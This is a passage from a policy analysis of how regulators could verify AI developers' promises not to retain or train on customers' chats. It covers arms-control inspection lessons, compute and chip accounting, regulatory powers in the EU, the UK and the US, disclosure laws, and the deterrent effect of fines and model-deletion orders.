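One way to verify what a model has been doing is to rerun some of its past work, which requires somebody to keep the prompts. This conflicts with zero data retention, a problem that doesn't arise with warheads. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so the objection is privacy, not expense. They suggest keeping prompts for just a few days, or letting customers keep their own and submit them on request. Inspectors could also choose a small sample from a list of hashes, and the developer would store only the chosen prompts. Customer-held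 logs fit a promise of zero retention best. They would help show which model answered a prompt, but they couldn't show that the developer had kept no copy.

### When openness is too dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why states make so few arms-control agreements, because a state can overcome that fear by letting the other side inspect enough of its territory. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak or how best to attack them. An agreement has to be open enough to reveal cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

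Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, the watching state relies on spies and satellites, and a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a failed attempt. S is the total value the deal saves the two states by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the first state would gain from being armed, compared with its payoff if it were caught and the deal collapsed. Future payoffs count slightly less than present ones, by the factor δ. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

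Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 5. The right side is then 0.8 and the left is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so the deal works only if τ is at least 31%. If spies and satellites would detect only 15% of attempts, the deal fails. Inspectors could raise τ, but what they learned would also make an attack or an arms race more attractive to the watching state. If the inspections needed to deter one side would tempt the other to exploit what it had learned, the states can't make a deal.

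Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the Gulf War. In their account, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement limited the construction of large warships, which states could monitor through espionage without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

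This argument applies less strongly to a company and its regulator, since they don't usually compete. But it might apply if the regulator belonged to a foreign government, or if police or intelligence services wanted the chats. Customers could then reasonably fear the inspection more than the breach. A regulator could reduce that fear by agreeing to use inspection data only to check the developer's promises. It could also choose outside checks where they work, as South Korea's regulator did when it examined the traffic from DeepSeek's app.

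A regulator also has a legal advantage over the IAEA, because a government can compel a company to open its records without first negotiating a deal that benefits both sides. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and their agreements with the agency limit how much time inspectors can spend at each plant. For a reactor, the routine limit is 50 person-days a year. Compelling a company to open its records is harder if the data is abroad or if the company's home government protects it.

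A refusal is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat it as a sign of a serious violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Iraq shows the risk of drawing that conclusion too quickly. When evidence is ambiguous, they suggest escalating gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, inspectors could ask a developer to switch off some of its computers during the investigation.

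### Data can be copied, but chips can be counted

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Promises about data are easier to check in one respect, because comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical more reliably than any scale can weigh plutonium, but hashes can't show how many other copies exist.

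A nuclear inspector can look for a gap in a known store, but copying data leaves no gap. If a developer stores one million chats and an engineer copies them all, the store still holds one million and has recorded no shipments, so the accounts balance. The inspector has to look for the extra copy, which could be almost anywhere. At five kilobytes per chat, it would take up five gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

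Inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation at an AI company than at a nuclear site. The IAEA plans its inspections partly around how long a state would need to turn material into bomb parts, which ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. A company can copy a dataset and delete the evidence in an afternoon, so even two hours' notice of an inspection may be too long unless someone outside the company already has the logs.

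Computing hardware resembles nuclear material more than data does. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Baker and colleagues compared several resources that AI requires. They rated high-end chips as relatively specialised, with a large physical footprint, and datasets as only somewhat specialised, with a small footprint. A regulator can therefore account for chips with less intrusion into unrelated work.

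Chips are also easier to trace because only a handful of companies make them and their key components. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

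Smaller hidden data centres are much harder to find. The table gives sizes in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip, and assumes no one has deliberately disguised the site.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
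| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 or more. Sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection if a state was hiding them. They note that the 10,000 threshold rests on a single study and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Proposals for AI inspections

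Most research on AI verification concentrates on computing. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that nuclear and AI verification would probably share several problems, such as protecting secrets and tracking items nationwide that have both civilian and military uses. He also thought states would be less willing to pay for AI inspections while AI security remained a low priority.

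*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first detailed verification systems. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build a secret stock. The snapshots would help inspectors check that the developer had declared all its runs, because a snapshot that matched no declared run would expose an undeclared one.

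Later papers added methods and compared them. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, focused on finding unauthorised development and left unauthorised use of finished models to future work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined ways to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not running a large training job, and check that test results are authentic. They pointed out that many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic regulation.

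Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. To check correctness, inspectors confirm that a developer has reported its computing accurately and that the reported work follows the rules. To check completeness, they then look for unreported work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to evade. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 20% of unreported jobs, they would catch little more than 20% of cheating overall.

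To carry out these checks, they describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- work by intelligence agencies

The first three need substantial research before they would be hard to evade. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but it is difficult to predict how well they would work.

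Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. By their count, Harack and colleagues' 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, includes both, along with cameras, cryptographic proofs of training, chip factory inspections and whistleblower protections. None of the 34 categories specifically covers tracing where training data came from. Proofs of training and reruns of declared work would use training data, but mainly to confirm what the chips had done.

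Accounting for computing can still help verify data promises, because it can show whether a developer's list of training runs is complete. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If its declared jobs and idle time add up to 7.1 million, inspectors should ask about the other 100,000 chip-hours. Secretly training a leading model on customers' chats would leave a far larger gap.

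Accounting for a developer's computing would not reveal a small training job. Training a 70-billion-parameter model further on a million chats of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At a realistic speed for an H100, that is about 300 chip-hours, or 0.004% of the month's total. A hundred chips in a container could finish it in three hours. The developer could also mix the chats into a declared run, which would leave no computing unaccounted for.

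Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their methods cover a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data. They may not cover a rule about all of it, such as "We never train on business customers' chats," because a developer could break such a rule with very little computing.

A regulator could therefore use the two kinds of check in sequence. Inspectors would use computing records to establish which large training runs took place, and could then demand the complete list of files for each run and compare it with the storage logs. For smaller jobs, they would depend more on the storage logs, marked chats and staff willing to report what they have seen. Devices that intercept data between chips might eventually reveal small jobs too, but they would also give inspectors access to far more of the private data that the promises are supposed to protect.

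## What regulators may demand and what follows a breach

A national regulator, unlike international inspectors, can penalise a company that refuses to open its records, but what it can learn depends on its legal powers. A regulator that can only demand documents learns what the developer has written down about its training data, while one that can also question engineers and run the model can check whether those documents are true.

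### Powers of investigation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and national regulators such as Ireland's DPC enforce it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which Parliament strengthened in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, enforces a similar law in the UK. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers a few very large platforms that the Commission has designated "gatekeepers", including Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive business practices.

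| Power | GDPR, Article 58 | UK | AI Act, Articles 91–93 | DMA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview staff | Depends on national law | Yes, if it suspects a breach | Not listed | With the person's consent | Yes, under oath |
| Enter premises | Yes, under national procedure | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Only by agreement or court order |
| Query a model | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named | Not named |
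| See code | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes, as "algorithms" | Through document demands |
| Outside report | The regulator can audit | Yes, at the company's expense | Experts can evaluate the model | The Commission can appoint auditors | Usually through a settlement |

Article 58 of the GDPR gives regulators access to all the information they need and to a company's "data processing equipment and means". It doesn't mention models, but a cluster of computers that trains on chats seems to fit that description. A regulator could argue that it is allowed to run a canary test on the cluster, though a developer might challenge this in court.

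The UK's 2025 Act gave the ICO two new powers. When it suspects a breach, it can now summon current and former staff for interview, whereas the older inspection rules let it interview only willing staff. Anyone who knowingly gives a false answer commits an offence. The ICO can also make a company pay for a report by an ICO-approved outside expert. Because the ICO chooses the subject, it could ask the expert to trace one set of chats through the company's systems. In the FTC's early assessments of Facebook, by contrast, assessors gave an opinion on the whole privacy programme.

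The AI Act is the only one of these laws that expressly lets a regulator test a general-purpose model. The Commission first asks for documents under Article 91. If they are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". Under Article 93, it can then require changes to the model, or restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use these powers. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

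However, the Commission can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act's own duties, and keeping promises to customers isn't one of them. The closest duty is to publish a summary of the training data. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. A developer that answers "no" has made a specific claim that the Commission can investigate. But a developer that trains on consumer chats will answer "yes", which doesn't show whether it also used business customers' chats.

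The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer to imposing a legal duty of data separation. Without a user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platform services with data from its other services. The Commission can enter a gatekeeper's offices, demand explanations of its data handling and see the results of its tests. It can't use these powers against an AI developer that is not a gatekeeper.

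### How regulators have used them on AI developers

So far, regulators have mostly questioned AI developers or told them to stop a practice. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT came back about a month later with new privacy controls. In August 2024, the DPC went to court to stop the social network X from training its Grok model on European users' public posts, and X agreed to suspend this use of the posts. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they used personal information from conversations with companion chatbots. The ICO has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over Grok, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026).

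None of these regulators has publicly reported searching a training dataset or testing a model's weights in these cases. However, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit against OpenAI in which a US court let data owners inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. If a court can grant private parties this access, a regulator could reasonably ask for at least the same.

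### Promises to the Irish and British regulators

On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on text that AI agents and similar tools extract from users' email and direct messages. The DPC told them that this training would break the GDPR. It was also concerned that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages.

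The DPC did not name the companies. It said it would "work to ensure that these commitments are upheld" and take further action if necessary, but gave no method or timetable for checking. Because the names are secret, even a company's own engineers may not recognise a breach.

The announcement also leaves the status of derived data unclear. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email from a friend, and the summary appears in the user's chat history. If the developer trains on that history, it could exclude the original email and still use its contents. An inspector could test for this by emailing canaries to an account with an agent and asking the agent to quote some of them. The inspector would later test the developer's next model for both the quoted and the unquoted canaries.

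Several companies also promised the DPC not to train on special category data, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation. A regulator can't check this promise without examining how the developer identifies such data. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the GDPR's conditions for using this kind of data clearly fits model training, and that collecting text broadly is likely to include some of it.

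The DPC regularly works with companies before they launch products. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss a planned product with supervisors, who try to find serious risks and change the design before the product uses anyone's data. The DPC compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop products under a regulator's guidance. It reports a large increase in AI cases, partly because of generative AI.

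Supervision of this kind is useful for training data because leaving a message out of a dataset is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model. A company may also be more open when it isn't defending itself against a fine. But a supervisor who comments on a design has not checked the system that engineers later build. TikTok gave the DPC a wrong description of its storage even in a formal inquiry, and a company could do the same in a voluntary discussion. The DPC could reduce this risk by opening an audit some months after launch and comparing the training records with the company's promises.

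The ICO took a similar approach with a larger group of developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator set up a programme in 2025 to supervise 11 developers. It chose them by their share of the UK market, their risk of breaking the rules and their use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026, it announced that ten had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because of its formal investigation into the company.

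The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights over their data, and tougher assessments of safeguards. According to Poireault, the ICO also expects developers to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk". That expectation is more useful to an inspector than a promise of clearer information, because a developer would need measurements to meet it, such as how many planted phone numbers its filters removed before training.

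The ICO made separate arrangements for AI agents that consumers can connect to their own accounts.

| Promise | Companies | What the regulator has said about checking |
|---|---|---|
| No training on private messages (Ireland, December) | Several, not named | It will work to ensure that companies keep their commitments |
| Better transparency, rights and safeguards (UK, October) | Ten, named | It is monitoring progress |
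| Scrutiny of the Muse agent (UK, November) | Meta | Meta will take part in a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme |
| Scrutiny of the "dots" assistants (UK, December) | OpenAI | OpenAI has agreed to a similar scheme |

According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops, but the statement gives no reporting schedule. According to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, the announcement about OpenAI doesn't give one either, and neither statement lists what would count as a problem. The article also cites a report that the ICO refused a freedom of information request for its correspondence with Meta about Muse.

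A regulator has good reason not to announce its tests in advance, since a company could prepare for them. But until the ICO reports at least how many tests it has run, outsiders can't tell whether its monitoring means reading a quarterly letter, searching storage logs or something in between.

Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* reports that, under the 2025 Act, a board-run Information Commission is replacing the ICO's single commissioner. The new body will take over the existing functions, so the developers' commitments should survive the change. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO concedes that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and is discussing the problem with the government. That could weaken enforcement, because a developer that failed to meet a commitment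 could cite this concession in its defence.

### Why California's disclosures are hard to test

Some laws require developers to describe their training data publicly, so that customers, journalists and competitors can look for problems. California's AB 2013, which took effect in 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information.

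An early version of the bill would have required "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed rough ranges for the number of data points. OpenAI's summary lists among its sources "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Buckmaster could not learn from this whether the company had trained on his Codex sessions, because it would be true either way. Google published one short statement for services ranging from advertising to its Gemini models. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but judged that none was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data.

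The law asks for less information than its purpose requires, which is called a specification gap. To find out whether a developer used a particular document, the document's owner needs to be able to submit it and get a yes-or-no answer. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. Even if one did, someone would need access to the real dataset to confirm that a "no" was true.

Enforcement is weak too. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and doesn't mention audits. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, which is hard to prove. A developer that gives full details may also help copyright owners sue it, so a vague summary is often safer.

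Food labels show that disclosure rules can fail even when a laboratory can easily test the product. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. Disclosures about training data are harder to check, because nobody can measure the share of business chats in a dataset by querying the finished model.

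Developers can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. When US law began to require labels for sesame, more products listed it, because falsely listing sesame was less risky for companies than failing to list it. Similarly, an AI developer can state that its data "may include" personal information, which no inspection can disprove.

xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. It also argued that the disclosures would help competitors more than consumers. Part of that objection is reasonable, since a detailed list of datasets could help a rival. A regulator could instead receive the details in confidence and require a narrower public statement, such as "No training run in 2026 used files from business customers' chats or anything computed from them." A single entry in a storage log could disprove that statement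 without revealing how the company trains its models.

### The White House deadlines

The US government has also asked for outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates follow from voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

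It is unclear whether either deadline covers promises about customers' data. An auditor hired to examine safety might test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without checking who can read chats. Internal controls could include rules for access to stored conversations, depending on the standards. Companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may omit requirements that the standards add. A company could avoid this with a contract that requires the auditor to test its published data promises and lists the records the auditor may see.

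### When a breach pays

Even a regulator with strong powers will miss some breaches, so companies' behaviour depends partly on what happens when it finds one. In the simplest model, a breach is unprofitable only if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

Suppose that training on business customers' chats would earn a developer €60 million, and that the fine would be €300 million. The breach is unprofitable if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the chance is only 5%, the fine would have to exceed €1.2 billion, which the law may not allow. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR limits fines to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion would therefore face at most €400 million, and the chance of detection would have to be above 15% even if the regulator always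 imposed the maximum.

Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the company pays the €300 million fine five years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the fine's present value is about €186 million. The chance of detection then has to exceed 32% for the fine to deter a breach.

The penalties differ greatly between laws. Twenty false statements under AB 2013 might cost a company $50,000, which would not deter a breach worth millions even if detection were certain. The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deception, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. It could penalise Twitter because the company was already under such an order.

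A company that breaks a promise unknowingly doesn't make this calculation about the breach, but it does decide how much to spend on preventing one. Suppose lineage tools would reduce the yearly chance of an accidental breach from 10% to 2%. If a breach has a 20% chance of detection and carries a €300 million fine, the tools would save the company an expected €4.8 million a year in fines. If the regulator raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected saving would rise to €12 million, and the company could justify a much larger engineering team.

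### Personal liability

A fine falls mainly on shareholders, and the managers responsible may have left by the time the company pays it. Personal liability affects the people who decide what to tell the regulator. A US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation for concealing the company's 2016 data breach, rather than for failing to prevent it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023.

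Regulators can make this kind of liability more useful by asking precise questions and requiring a named executive to sign the answers. The 2019 order against Facebook similarly required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance. An executive can sign a statement that the company has "appropriate safeguards" at little risk, but a sensible executive would ask an engineer to check the logs before signing a statement that no training job has read the business chat store since January.

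This approach may make managers afraid to ask questions whose answers they would have to report. A regulator could therefore punish false statements and the destruction of records, but treat an honest mistake more leniently if the company corrects it quickly.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

A company that pays a fine may still keep a model it trained on forbidden data. The FTC addressed this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required it to delete former users' photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

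Deletion can deter a breach much more strongly than a fine. If V is the value of the model that the company would lose, the condition becomes

p × (F + V) > G.

In the illustration above, if the developer also stood to lose a model worth €900 million, a 5% chance of detection, rather than 20%, would be enough to make the breach unprofitable. But the loss may be far out of proportion to the offence. If a few thousand chats got into the training data of a model that millions of people use, a regulator might hesitate to destroy the model, and a company that expected this would not be deterred.

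Removing only the influence of the forbidden data, known as machine unlearning, would be more proportionate, but the ICO concluded in its consultation on generative AI that this had not yet proved feasible in practice, according to Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025). The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model itself. A regulator might let a developer keep selling the old model for a few months while it trained a replacement without the forbidden data.

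Someone also has to confirm the deletion. Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The settlement did not provide for an outside inspection, and the FTC does not appear to have published any independent check. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use Ever users' data. If so, the order harmed its business less than losing its current product would have.

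Besides collecting a sworn statement, an inspector could use storage records to list every copy of the weights, including backups and copies held by cloud providers, and watch staff delete them. Remote attestation could later confirm that customers were using a different model. The inspector would also need a list of models trained on the deleted model's outputs, since those may retain some of what it learned. The regulator should keep one sealed copy of the weights until any appeal is over, because they may be the best evidence of the breach. If the developer has already published the weights, an order can stop the developer from using them but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.
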